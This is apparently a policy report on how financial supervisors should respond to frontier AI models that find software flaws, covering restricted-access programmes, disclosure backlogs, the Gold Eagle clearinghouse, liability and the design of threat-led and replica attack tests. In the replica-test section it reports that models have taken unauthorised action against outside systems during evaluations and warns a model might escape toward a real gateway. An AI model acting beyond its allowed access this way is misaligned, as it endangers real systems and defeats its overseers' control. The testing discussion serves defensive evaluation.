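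The ESRB describes OpenAI's Daybreak programme and Glasswing as controlled schemes for selected technology firms, financial institutions and governments. It notes that some developers restrict access tightly, while others admit more users by sorting them into tiers. In a tiered scheme, users who prove more about their identity and their work get a more capable model, or one that refuses less. Anthropic adopted tiers on 6 October. Security professionals can now apply for one of three levels, all of which include Claude Mythos 5.1, and Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access.

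### What the search turned up

On 22 May, Anthropic reported in its first detailed count that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades, in about six weeks. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' totals, because the details stay private until users have installed the patches.

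What happens after discovery is easier to see in open-source software. Anthropic ran the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 6,202 flaws that it estimated to be of high or critical severity. Six security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be high or critical. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 such flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report.

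The totals for all grades of severity show how the work piled up:

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | about 2,500 | 202 or 421 |
| 2 November | nearly 38,000 | 5,087 | 629 |

The May and November figures come from Anthropic. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, while the company claimed 421 on its dashboard.

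Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day and learned of about three patches a day. The number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the list, even if Anthropic sent nothing more. The situation is probably somewhat better than this, since some maintainers patch without announcing it and many of the reports were recent. Still, some maintainers had asked Anthropic as early as May to slow down.

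Garrity also doubts the quality of the findings. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. A firm that receives a hundred findings that such a model rates as serious should perhaps expect about half to be serious, and plan its staffing accordingly.

Anthropic's claim that 91.4 per cent of its findings are real is harder to judge. By September it had withdrawn 245 findings and marked two as duplicates, while maintainers had fixed 202 of those in the ledger. Withdrawn and duplicate findings made up 55 per cent of those with a final result, but withdrawing a bad report takes less time than writing a patch, and about 2,100 reports were still open. If all of those turn out to be valid, the share falls to about ten per cent, close to the 8.6 per cent that Anthropic's claim implies.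 Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities and so has an interest in the argument, but his figures come from Anthropic's ledger.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it odd that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic asked the public to trust it instead of releasing details. The cryptographic fingerprints that Anthropic published in April will eventually answer part of his complaint, but they can't show what its partners found.

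The patches that are released create more work for the firms that install them. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026) counted 622 vulnerabilities in that month's release, plus another 427 in the code that Microsoft's browser is built on. The October 2025 release covered 172, according to Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday* (2025).

Companies repaired their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning product, its customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was because the companies controlled the software they were fixing, whereas an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer. A bank may therefore fix more flaws in its own programs with a weaker model and a team allowed to change the code than with a stronger model and no such team.

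### The case for a small circle and the case for a wide one

Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like Mythos Preview. It argues that releasing the model to everyone without them would make attacks easy for almost anyone. Restricting it at first to the "most systemically important" defenders would give them a head start, and their repairs would protect everybody else. For example, the model found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used a forged certificate to make a fake bank website look legitimate. Once the library's maintainers had patched the flaw, a bank could benefit from the fix without having used the model.

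People who want wide access point first to the number of defenders who need help. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, wants to "level the playing field" by getting findings to small operators and local governments that can't look for flaws themselves. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics fears that government review could delay defensive tools. Anthropic accepts much of this, and wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. There is also a lot of software that no vendor will ever check. Microsoft can repair Windows for everyone, but it won't review a credit union's in-house loan program or notice that its firewall is badly set up.

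How widely to grant early access depends largely on where the dangerous flaws are. If most are in shared software, a few dozen well-chosen vendors can fix them, and each additional user adds risk for little gain. If most are in firms' own code and settings, limiting access to a small group leaves most of them unfixed. The Citrix Bleed attacks don't fit either case neatly, because the vendor had fixed the flaw but some firms hadn't installed the patch.

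Wide access also relies on vetting. Britain's NCSC has found attackers using closed models through illegal resellers, and a programme with thousands of members offers more accounts to steal or rent. But limiting access to a small group helps only for a short time, because rivals catch up within months. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards it needed for general release, and a week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it evidently considered adequate.

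The most defensible arrangement is probably to restrict access to the makers of shared software for a short period, then open it to other firms in tiers, on dates announced beforehand. This would give the makers time to repair their software and let other firms know when they would get access.

### Small banks, European institutions and poorer countries

Community banks in the United States worried that large banks had early access to Mythos Preview while they had to defend themselves without it. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* reports that they therefore welcomed the help with defensive tools that Executive Order 14409 promises small operators. The headline overstates the order, which includes covered frontier models only "where appropriate", according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). At the end of July, the law firm said only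 that small operators might see wider access.

A small bank also needs people who can use the tool. The ESRB points out that some costs of defence, such as licences, specialist staff and dealing with regulators, are largely fixed, so they weigh more on small institutions. A bank with two IT employees could run a model over its systems and have 300 findings the next day, but have nobody who can judge which ones matter.

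Institutions in small countries face a different problem. If a bank serving every household in a country of five million stopped operating, the whole country would be affected. But the bank would look unimportant by the measure Anthropic used to describe most of its partners, because it can't put 100 million people at risk. Although Anthropic did not present that figure as an entry rule, a supervisor in such a country should ask whether it works as one.

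Developing economies have few alternatives. Glasswing's June expansion covered more than 15 of the world's nearly 200 countries, and Anthropic promised to expand it much further later. Almost none of the remaining countries can build a national model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and that the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times each year. A central bank outside the programme must mostly wait for vendors elsewhere to find and fix the flaws in the products it uses.

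### The export order of June 2026

Even institutions that had access could lose it. The export controls of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy in their contracts.

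According to the ESRB, mainly institutions based in the United States had access at first. A few other jurisdictions followed, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered its model to EU institutions. Both programmes later admitted some EU institutions, though not from every member state. Anthropic then revoked access to its latest models, citing the order, and the ESRB described Glasswing as "effectively halted" in its July note.

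The cut-off was temporary. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported in mid-July that the administration had relaxed the order within weeks. In October Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to qualifying security professionals and did not mention a nationality requirement, but it also did not say how many European members had regained access.

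The ESRB concludes that EU institutions can't count on early access to future models. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments negotiate guarantees of access, share capability within a region and keep open-weight models in reserve. An open-weight model would be weaker, but no foreign government could switch off a copy already on a bank's own computers. Supervisors already ask banks how they would manage if a major supplier failed, and they can ask the same about a model that a bank uses to find flaws or monitor its network.

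### How Gold Eagle handles a report

Executive Order 14409 also told the US Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for flaws that AI models find. The government launched it on 14 July 2026 as Gold Eagle. The Treasury manages it, with CISA and the Pentagon, and taking part is voluntary. Suppose that a bank's security team uses a model and finds a flaw in a remote-access product that many banks use. The report would go through these stages:

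1. Scanning: participants coordinate who searches which software, so that ten teams don't all examine the same product.
2. Intake: the bank submits its finding, and Gold Eagle collects it with reports from AI developers and other firms.
3. Validation: Gold Eagle checks whether the flaw is real and merges duplicate reports.
4. Priority: government and industry engineers decide which flaws need attention first. CISA and CERT/CC already share a method that ranks flaws by urgency without giving them a numerical score.
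5. Disclosure: a report that meets the rules for coordinated disclosure becomes a case in VINCE, CERT/CC's web platform, where the coordinators and the vendor can work on it in private.
6. Distribution: software makers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure receive the patch, or instructions for reducing the danger until there is one.

Early accounts differed on how Gold Eagle related to VINCE, the Carnegie Mellon platform. At the launch, officials described VINCE as the intake. In August, CISA described Gold Eagle as an additional reporting channel that screens submissions before they become VINCE cases (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

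Distributing the findings is the part that matters most to a hospital or water company, and it was the least finished. Officials said in July that they were still building a way to pass findings on without leaking them. According to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the government had also not explained which operators would see the findings, how long the findings would stay secret, or whether anybody would have to install the patches.

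### Results and doubts

The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws, but gave no figures. A month later, Gold Eagle's value was still unclear, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure firm Luta Security, urged the government to record a baseline immediately because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

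She saw value in a body that checks findings, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. She worried most about staffing, because CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts and reports could wait for weeks or months. The same shortage slowed Glasswing at an earlier step in the process. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers.

Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, saw no need for Gold Eagle. He said that Congress had given the job to CISA and that the government should restore that agency's staff and its relationships with industry. Others doubted that the Treasury had the expertise. The Treasury knows the banks, some of which were among the first to use Mythos Preview, but the volunteers who must write the software patches have worked with CERT/CC for decades.

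Private coordinators have appeared as well. IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell, the Linux Foundation created Akrites, and Chainguard created Athena. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said in August that he hoped to cooperate with the others and that every flaw would need a flowchart of whom to tell and in what order. Two months later Chainguard broke the PHP embargo, which suggests that such a flowchart needs some means of enforcement.

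### When a report becomes evidence

A bank that reports a flaw creates a dated record that it knew about it. If thieves use the flaw before the bank fixes it, customers can cite the report in court and an examiner can ask why the repair took so long. Shortly after the launch, Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, relayed a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The worry is reasonable because the Treasury runs Gold Eagle and the OCC is part of the Treasury.

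The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields firms that meet its conditions from liability for sharing cyber threat information with the government. It also exempts the information from public-records requests, protects cooperation between competitors from antitrust law, and preserves legal privilege. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) adds that the Act restricts how regulators may use what firms share.

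K&L Gates warns that these protections may not cover a report sent through a university's platform, because that may not count as sharing with the federal government. The law firm suggests looking at Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, a separate federal programme that also limits public disclosure and regulatory use of the reports it accepts.

The Act also keeps expiring. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods, with gaps between them. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want protection until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal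 include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A White House official said at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

Even a small legal risk can stop a useful report. Let b be what a bank gains by reporting a flaw, e what other firms gain, and c the legal cost that the bank expects. The bank has a financial reason to report only if

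b > c

but the sector as a whole gains from the report whenever b + e is greater than c. Suppose that reporting a flaw in a shared product saves the bank $50,000 and saves 200 other banks the same amount each, or $10 million in all. If the bank sees a one per cent chance of a $10 million lawsuit, its expected legal cost is $100,000. It stays silent to avoid a net loss of $50,000, and the others lose $10 million. The figures are invented, but the gap between b and e is large whenever many firms share a product.

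No other firm runs a bank's own code, so for a flaw in that code e is close to zero and a national clearinghouse has little use for the report. The bank should repair the flaw and keep its own record. Gold Eagle could remove much of the liability problem by asking firms to report only flaws in shared products, without saying where they use those products.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a firm from a particular legal consequence if it meets stated conditions. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, former security chief of the US immigration service, argues for one that would protect companies from the legal risks of reporting voluntarily. He says the lack of detail about this protection could make companies hesitate to report, especially when a flaw has no fix yet.

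Without such protection, a careful bank can end up worse off than one that never looked for flaws, because running a strong model over its systems creates a record of known flaws that a court can read. Early access makes this problem worse because it uncovers far more flaws than any firm can repair at once.

A safe harbour should protect the act of reporting a flaw without excusing delay in fixing it. Otherwise, firms could report a flaw to excuse themselves from fixing it, and customers who lose money have a fair claim against a bank that knew about the danger for six months. Regulators and plaintiffs could not use the report itself against the bank, but they could still use evidence from elsewhere, such as an examination or a breach. The bank would lose its protection if it neither repaired the flaw nor reduced the danger by an agreed date. Banks would object that such dates are hard to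 meet when the patch has to come from a vendor, so the condition should cover what the bank can do itself, such as disconnecting the product.

The researchers who find flaws have weaker legal protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors to decline charges over good-faith security research. K&L Gates points out that any administration can change this policy, and that it doesn't bind states or private litigants.

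### What a supervisor can do about access and reporting

Developers decide which firms get early access to their models, but a supervisor can press them to publish their criteria. Good criteria would cover how many other firms depend on the applicant, whether it can keep the model secure, and whether it has the staff to fix the vulnerabilities it finds. They would also cover the applicant's importance to its country or sector, as well as the number of people affected worldwide. Developers should tell rejected applicants why they were turned down and when they can apply again.

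The supervisor can also nominate firms for early access, because it may know about dependencies that a developer has never heard of. Ongoing Operations and FedComp, two suppliers involved in the 2023 outage at 60 credit unions, would not be obvious choices for a developer compiling a list of critical organisations. Giving the model to suppliers like these would help credit unions more than giving it to 60 credit unions separately.

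Small firms can pool access for the systems they run themselves. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry initiatives to frontier models so that institutions could respond together. One team could hold the licence, search each member's systems, sort the findings and help with repairs. If the team cost $1.2 million a year, 60 credit unions would pay $20,000 each, far less than the salary of one specialist. The team would also hold details of all 60 members' weaknesses in one place, so it should keep each member's findings separate and delete them after repair. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes California's AI Cyber Defense Program, announced in August 2026, which is meant to support flaw detection and incident response across state systems and critical infrastructure. The program could show whether a state can provide some of these services.

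Before a firm starts a large search, its supervisor should ask who will handle the results. If a model finds 40 real flaws a week and the staff can repair 10, the firm will have 360 known, unrepaired flaws after 12 weeks. It would do better to search its most important systems first, and only as fast as its staff can make repairs. The supervisor should not treat few findings as a failure or many as proof of bad security, since either judgment would encourage firms to search less honestly.

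A supervisor can partly protect reporting firms without waiting for Congress. It can state in writing that it will not start an enforcement case based on a Gold Eagle report, keep those reports away from the examiners who rate the bank, and explain which failures to repair would end the protection. The OCC could make this promise for national banks, and the NCUA for credit unions. Neither could stop a customer from suing, so banks would still need Congress to renew the 2015 Act.

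## Testing a sector's systems against a new model

A bank with early access to a new model can use it to count the flaws in its own software. Its supervisor needs more than one test, because it also needs to know whether an attacker with that model could stop payments, whether the bank's staff would notice, and how long they would take to restore service.

| Test | Question it answers | What comes under attack |
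|---|---|---|
| Model red teaming | What can people get this model to do? | The model's safeguards and small test programs |
| Attack on a simulated network | Can the model take over a whole organisation's computers? | An invented or copied network |
| Threat-led penetration test | Could skilled attackers reach this firm's essential systems, and would anyone notice? | One firm's live systems |
| Sector exercise or stress test | If an attack succeeds, can firms and authorities keep services running or restore them? | Plans, staff and backups at many firms |

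AI institutes test models and supervisors test firms, so neither knows how a particular bank would cope with a new model. The supervisor may know how the bank coped with human attackers last year, and the institute may know how the model performs against an invented company. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every run, but that doesn't show whether the bank's security staff would have caught it.

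### How a threat-led penetration test works

An ordinary penetration test looks for technical weaknesses, often in a single system. A threat-led test imitates a likely attacker targeting a whole firm, including its staff, and runs on the live systems that customers use. British financial regulators have used such tests since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018, according to its *TIBER-EU Guide* (2025). The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance, has since made the tests compulsory for important firms. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) notes that significant banks must undergo one at least every three years.

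The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which follows TIBER-EU closely. They cover systemically important banks, clearing houses, securities depositories, the largest trading venues and insurers, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can excuse a firm if its size or risks don't justify a test. For a bank that it selects, the test goes like this:

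1. Scoping: the bank appoints a small "control team" of senior staff, who run the test in secret. It has six months to propose which critical functions the testers should attack, and both its board and the authority must approve the choice.
2. Intelligence: an outside company spends about four weeks working out who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it. The head of the control team picks at least three of the scenarios it proposes.
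3. Attack: testers attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks and report every week. The bank's defenders don't know about the test. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network.
4. Replay: the testers write a report within four weeks. Within ten weeks the defenders write their own, and the two sides go through the attack together.
5. Repair: once the authority has accepted the reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan, which gives the cause of each weakness, the people responsible and the expected date of completion.

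The authority assigns a test manager and at least one alternate. It approves the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan, and it can reject testers who lack the required experience. The Commission encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the bank during its test, which should make it easier for the bank to treat the test as practice.

CBEST works similarly. The regulator names the important services, the firm proposes the systems behind them, and they agree on what the testers should try to steal, alter or block. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* suggests about six weeks for preparation, ten for intelligence, 14 for the attack and four for closing. That is less than eight months, but the average test takes nine to 12. The guide also tells testers to report a firm that has hidden weak systems from them or tipped off its security staff.

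These tests find weaknesses. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* counted 469 successful tactics across 13 CBEST tests, or 36 per test. But he called the tests "limited point in time assessments" and wanted firms to add their own automated testing. His criticism matters more now that new models arrive every few months.

### Tests that take longer than the models

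Suppose an authority had told a bank to start a DORA test on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the bank took its full six months for scoping and every approval came immediately, the simulated attack would have begun in early November. By then Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 had been released, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have followed about two weeks into the attack. The testers would have finished in late January 2027 at the earliest, and the repair plan might not have been due until June.

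Stress tests take even longer. In April 2026, the Bank of England launched one about the loss of a cloud provider. Its findings are due in summer 2027, according to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. The Bank plans to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 test. On a similar timetable, those findings would come out in summer 2028.

How much the delay matters depends on the finding. If a bank's staff overlooked an intruder for six weeks, that weakness remains when a better model comes out, and fixing it becomes more urgent. If the testers failed to get in, the result soon becomes outdated, because they had only the tools available at the time. A supervisor can therefore rely more on an old test that a bank failed than on one it passed.

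The EU rules leave some room to keep a test current. One of the chosen scenarios may involve an attacker who doesn't exist yet, and the control team and test managers can agree to change the plan during the attack. It would be sensible to describe that attacker by ability rather than by model name, because "an attacker who has a working exploit on the day of every patch" will stay relevant longer than "an attacker with Mythos Preview".

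The rules also allow pooled tests, in which several firms that share a supplier are tested together. At least one scenario in a pooled test must include the supplier's own systems. Such a test would have suited the credit unions that depended on Ongoing Operations.

### Exercises that start after the break-in

In January 2024 the ECB began a stress test of how banks would recover from a successful cyberattack. The scenario, reproduced in MFSA's *ECB concludes cyber resilience stress test*, assumed that all preventive measures had failed and that an attack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. All 109 banks in the test filled in a questionnaire and sent documents. A sample of 28 also had to carry out a real recovery of their IT systems and prove that it had worked, and supervisors visited them to check, according to Lider's *ECB conducts cyber resilience testing of 109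 banks in the eurozone* (2024).

The ECB (2024) concluded that the banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. The Paypers' *ECB cyber resilience stress test reveals banks' strengths and gaps* reports that the ECB wanted the banks, among other things, to meet their recovery goals, assess their dependence on critical suppliers and estimate their losses from an attack. The results fed into the ECB's yearly review of each bank but did not change how much capital any bank had to hold.

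The scenario assumed a successful attack, so its lessons should remain fairly useful as new models appear, because restoring a ruined database takes about as long whether a person or a model ruined it. But 81 of the banks only described their recovery, which is much weaker evidence than restoring a working system. A bank that can restore its own databases on an ordinary day may also have to wait if 50 others need the same supplier's engineers.

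British stress tests have looked more closely at how firms affect one another. After the 2022 test, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee revised how much disruption to payments it would tolerate. The 2024 test showed that a bank can protect itself by cutting its link to an infected payment system, but that doing so may stop its customers' payments. Firms therefore need to know in advance which links they can cut and for how long.

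The authorities were slow to put an attacker with a frontier model into these exercises. In July, Bailey's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026) told Parliament's Treasury Committee that future tests would probably need to give more weight to disruption at many firms at once. An industry group co-chaired by the Bank ran a large simulation in October, but the scenario was a failure at a global cloud provider. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank was updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do and had scheduled a December exercise on how authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI.

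Colliander (2026) reports in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* that the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors also agreed on joint exercises against AI-driven attacks, at a meeting in Bangkok in October. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, describes them as "tabletop" drills, in which officials talk through a crisis. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* points out that such exercises don't necessarily involve breaking into live servers, whereas CBEST does. A tabletop drill may reveal that two central banks disagree about who should call the cloud provider, but it can't test whether a model could get into a bank, because the organisers decide that when they write the scenario.

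Organisers could at least base the scenario on measurements. AISI's results include a median time and cost for taking over an undefended network, and Anthropic's patch experiments show how soon an exploit can follow a patch. If organisers assume that attackers need three weeks to build an exploit, the exercise won't prepare participants for a faster attack.

### A test of a payment gateway

A supervisor could learn more about a particular model by having it attack a copy of one important system. This could be a payment gateway, which receives payment instructions from shops and banking apps, checks them and passes them on to the card or bank networks. Many firms may use the same gateway software, so one test could help all of them. The gateway's operator would build the copy, and a body such as AISI would supply the model and run the attacks, since few supervisors could do either.

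The replica should have the same software versions, settings and monitoring as the real gateway, but invented customers and money. It should have no route to the internet, and its passwords should work nowhere else, because a model that escaped might search for the real gateway. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that models have taken unauthorised action against outside systems in evaluations run by AISI and by the developers.

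Before the first run, the organisers write down what counts as success. For example, the attacker might have to make the gateway accept a forged payment, or stop it from processing payments for two hours. Without a written goal, testers will be tempted to count whatever the model achieved as a success.

The new model, its predecessor and a team of professional human testers then each try to reach the goal, with the same starting access and time limit. Comparing the two models shows how much has changed, and the human team's results help establish whether that change matters. If people could already break in within a day, the new model has mainly made the attack cheaper.

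Both models should also use the same harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and lets it run commands. If only the new model gets an improved harness, nobody can tell whether the model or the harness made the difference. The Bank of England considers harness design important enough to have published guidance on it for defenders, in *Frontier AI*. But real attackers will use the best harness they can find, so the organisers should add some runs with the best one for each model. They should switch off the models' safeguards for the main comparison and repeat a few runs with the safeguards on, because many criminals will have to get past them.

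Security staff should monitor the replica and respond as they normally would, without knowing which attacker they face. They will be more alert than usual because they know a test is under way. They will also learn from one run to the next, so the organisers should put the runs in random order and reset the replica each time. For each run, the organisers should record whether the attack succeeded, how long it took, what it cost, and when the staff first noticed it.

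### How many runs are enough

If the new model succeeds in 6 of 10 runs and its predecessor in 2 of 10, the threefold difference could be due to luck. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in six. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the new model's true success rate could be between about 31 and 83 per cent, and its predecessor's between about 6 and 51 per cent.

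With four times as many runs and the same proportions, the ranges shrink to about 45 to 74 per cent and 11 to 35 per cent. Luck would now produce such a gap less than one time in a thousand. The full results might look like this, with every figure invented:

| Measure | New model | Predecessor | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Successes | 24 | 8 | 2 |
| Median time to success | 9 hours | 21 hours | 60 hours |
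| Total cost | $8,000 | $6,000 | $120,000 |
| Cost per success | $333 | $750 | $60,000 |
| Successes that defenders missed for at least an hour | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The new model is clearly better than its predecessor here. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, said jointly that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and at a much lower cost. These results would support their claim about cost, but they wouldn't show that the model succeeds more often than skilled people do, because four human runs are too few.

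The difference in missed attacks, six against one, is also inconclusive, because two equally stealthy models would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. A supervisor mainly worried about undetected attacks would need more runs.

Model runs are cheap. Eighty runs would cost about $13,400 at $168 each, which is what GPT-6.2 Astra cost per run on AISI's network. The defenders' time is more expensive, because somebody has to watch for hours. One compromise is to monitor every run automatically and have people watch a quarter of them.

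More runs on the same replica can't show how well other gateways would resist attack. All 24 successes might come from a single flaw, just as nearly all of Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits relied on the same two flaws. Once the vendor fixed that flaw, the success rate might drop to zero. The organisers would do better to spread the 40 runs for each model over four different gateways, and to repeat some of them after the vendors fix any flaws found.

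Failure is even harder to interpret. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts has about a 6 per cent chance of failing every attempt in a test of ten. An attacker with the same model can keep trying until an attempt succeeds, which takes four attempts on average, unless the failed ones alert the defenders.

### Replicas, outages, leaks and staff

The main objection to tests on replicas, made in Bailey's letter, is that success in a simulation does not by itself show that a model could reliably attack well-defended real targets. A replica may be easier to attack than the real system because nobody defends it properly, or harder because it lacks a weakness such as a forgotten server. If the model got in through a badly set permission, the operator can check the live gateway for the same permission without attacking it. The next threat-led test can then try the rest of the route.

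Live tests avoid this problem but may cause an outage. The Commission's rules list system crashes, lost or altered data and interrupted services as risks, and the head of the control team can suspend a test if any of these seems likely. Stopping a test in time would be harder with a model on the live system, because it can do a great deal in the minutes before a person intervenes. For now, human testers should carry out the model's plan one step at a time. This makes the test less realistic, since part of the danger is the model's speed, but testers can measure speed on the replica without risk to customers.

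Test results can also help attackers. British firms remove system names, network addresses and configuration details from CBEST reports before sending them to the regulator, and EU authorities can ask for reports without sensitive information. The regulators publish general lessons each year, such as the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024), so that untested firms can learn from the tests. Any flaw that a gateway test finds in the vendor's software should go to the vendor under coordinated disclosure, and the supervisor should not publish the success rate for a named product until customers have had time to install the fix.

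The shortage of staff is harder to solve. An authority with 30 banks to test every three years must start ten tests a year. If each takes 60 weeks, about a dozen will be running at any time, each with a test manager and an alternate. Adding a separate test for every new model would overwhelm such an authority. Outside testers may be scarce as well. The rules require their team to have a manager with five years' experience and two other members with at least two years each, but let banks hire less qualified people in exceptional cases.

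A shared replica needs fewer people. Once it exists, testers can run the next model against it within days, and a small supervisor can use the results if its firms run the same software. But somebody has to keep the replica up to date, or after a year it will no longer match the real gateway.

### What each result would justify

How much evidence a supervisor needs depends on what it wants firms to do. Reporting patching times takes firms little effort, so an alarming result from model red teaming is enough reason to ask for them. Ordering a particular bank to change its systems requires more evidence, because the red team didn't test those systems.

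An attack on a simulated network can justify somewhat more. After AISI published its December results, the NCSC considered risk assessments from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. Telling firms to redo such assessments is a reasonable response to a result about an invented company. If the simulation copies a system that firms use, the supervisor can be more specific. Six successes against two would justify paying for more runs and asking operators to check the settings involved. Twenty-four against eight, repeated on several gateways, would justify requiring every firm that uses the product to change those settings by a certain date.

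A threat-led test gives the supervisor grounds to require the tested firm to fix the weaknesses that testers found, and to check that it has. The results are much weaker evidence about other firms, unless a weakness is in a product those firms also use or appears repeatedly across tests.

Sector exercises justify changes that no single firm would make. If ten banks can't restore payments within two days because they all depend on one supplier, the supervisor can demand a better way to recover. Bailey says the Bank is considering two options: rebuilding systems from scratch in an isolated environment, and a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service. Both are expensive, so the supervisor should first see some banks attempt a real recovery, as the ECB did with 28 banks.

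If a sector's systems do well in a test, the supervisor shouldn't relax its requirements for long. It should record which model the testers used and repeat the test when a clearly stronger model appears. If it can't afford to repeat the test, it should treat the systems' ability to withstand the stronger model as unknown instead of relying on the old pass.

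## What supervisors tell the firms they oversee

Once a supervisor has decided that a new model matters, it has to tell its firms. It can call a few chief executives to a meeting, publish a statement, write to every bank or change the rules. The choice affects who hears the message and what happens to a firm that ignores it.

| Instrument | Who hears it | What a firm has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
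| Private summons | A few chief executives | Attend, then whatever the officials can persuade it to do | US Treasury and Federal Reserve meeting with bank chiefs |
| Public statement | Everyone | Nothing new, though an examiner may ask about it later | British joint statement of May 2026 |
| Dear-CEO letter | The heads of many firms, and usually the public | Often reply or send in a plan by a set date | ECB letter of July 2026 |
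| Formal warning | Authorities and the public | Nothing directly, since its main audience is supervisors | ESRB warning of June 2026 |
| Examination finding | One firm, in confidence | Repair the weakness that examiners found | ECB findings from on-site inspections |
| Binding rule | Every firm in its scope | Comply or face a penalty | The EU's DORA |

Banks take a supervisor's letter seriously because the supervisor can also inspect them, record a finding and enforce the rule behind the letter. The ESRB supervises no banks and can do none of this, so its warning works only if other authorities act on it.

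### How quickly the messages came

The first messages came within days and asked for little. This table counts days from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve meet the heads of large banks |
| 15 April | 8 | Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issues an advisory on frontier AI |
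| April | before 24 | South Korea's financial regulator holds an emergency session with industry groups |
| Second half of April | 8 to 23 | Regulators in Singapore and Australia tell financial firms, through the press, to strengthen their defences |
| 15 May | 38 | The Bank of England, the FCA and the British Treasury publish a joint statement |
| By 29 May | 52 | The ECB urges banks to fix flaws faster |
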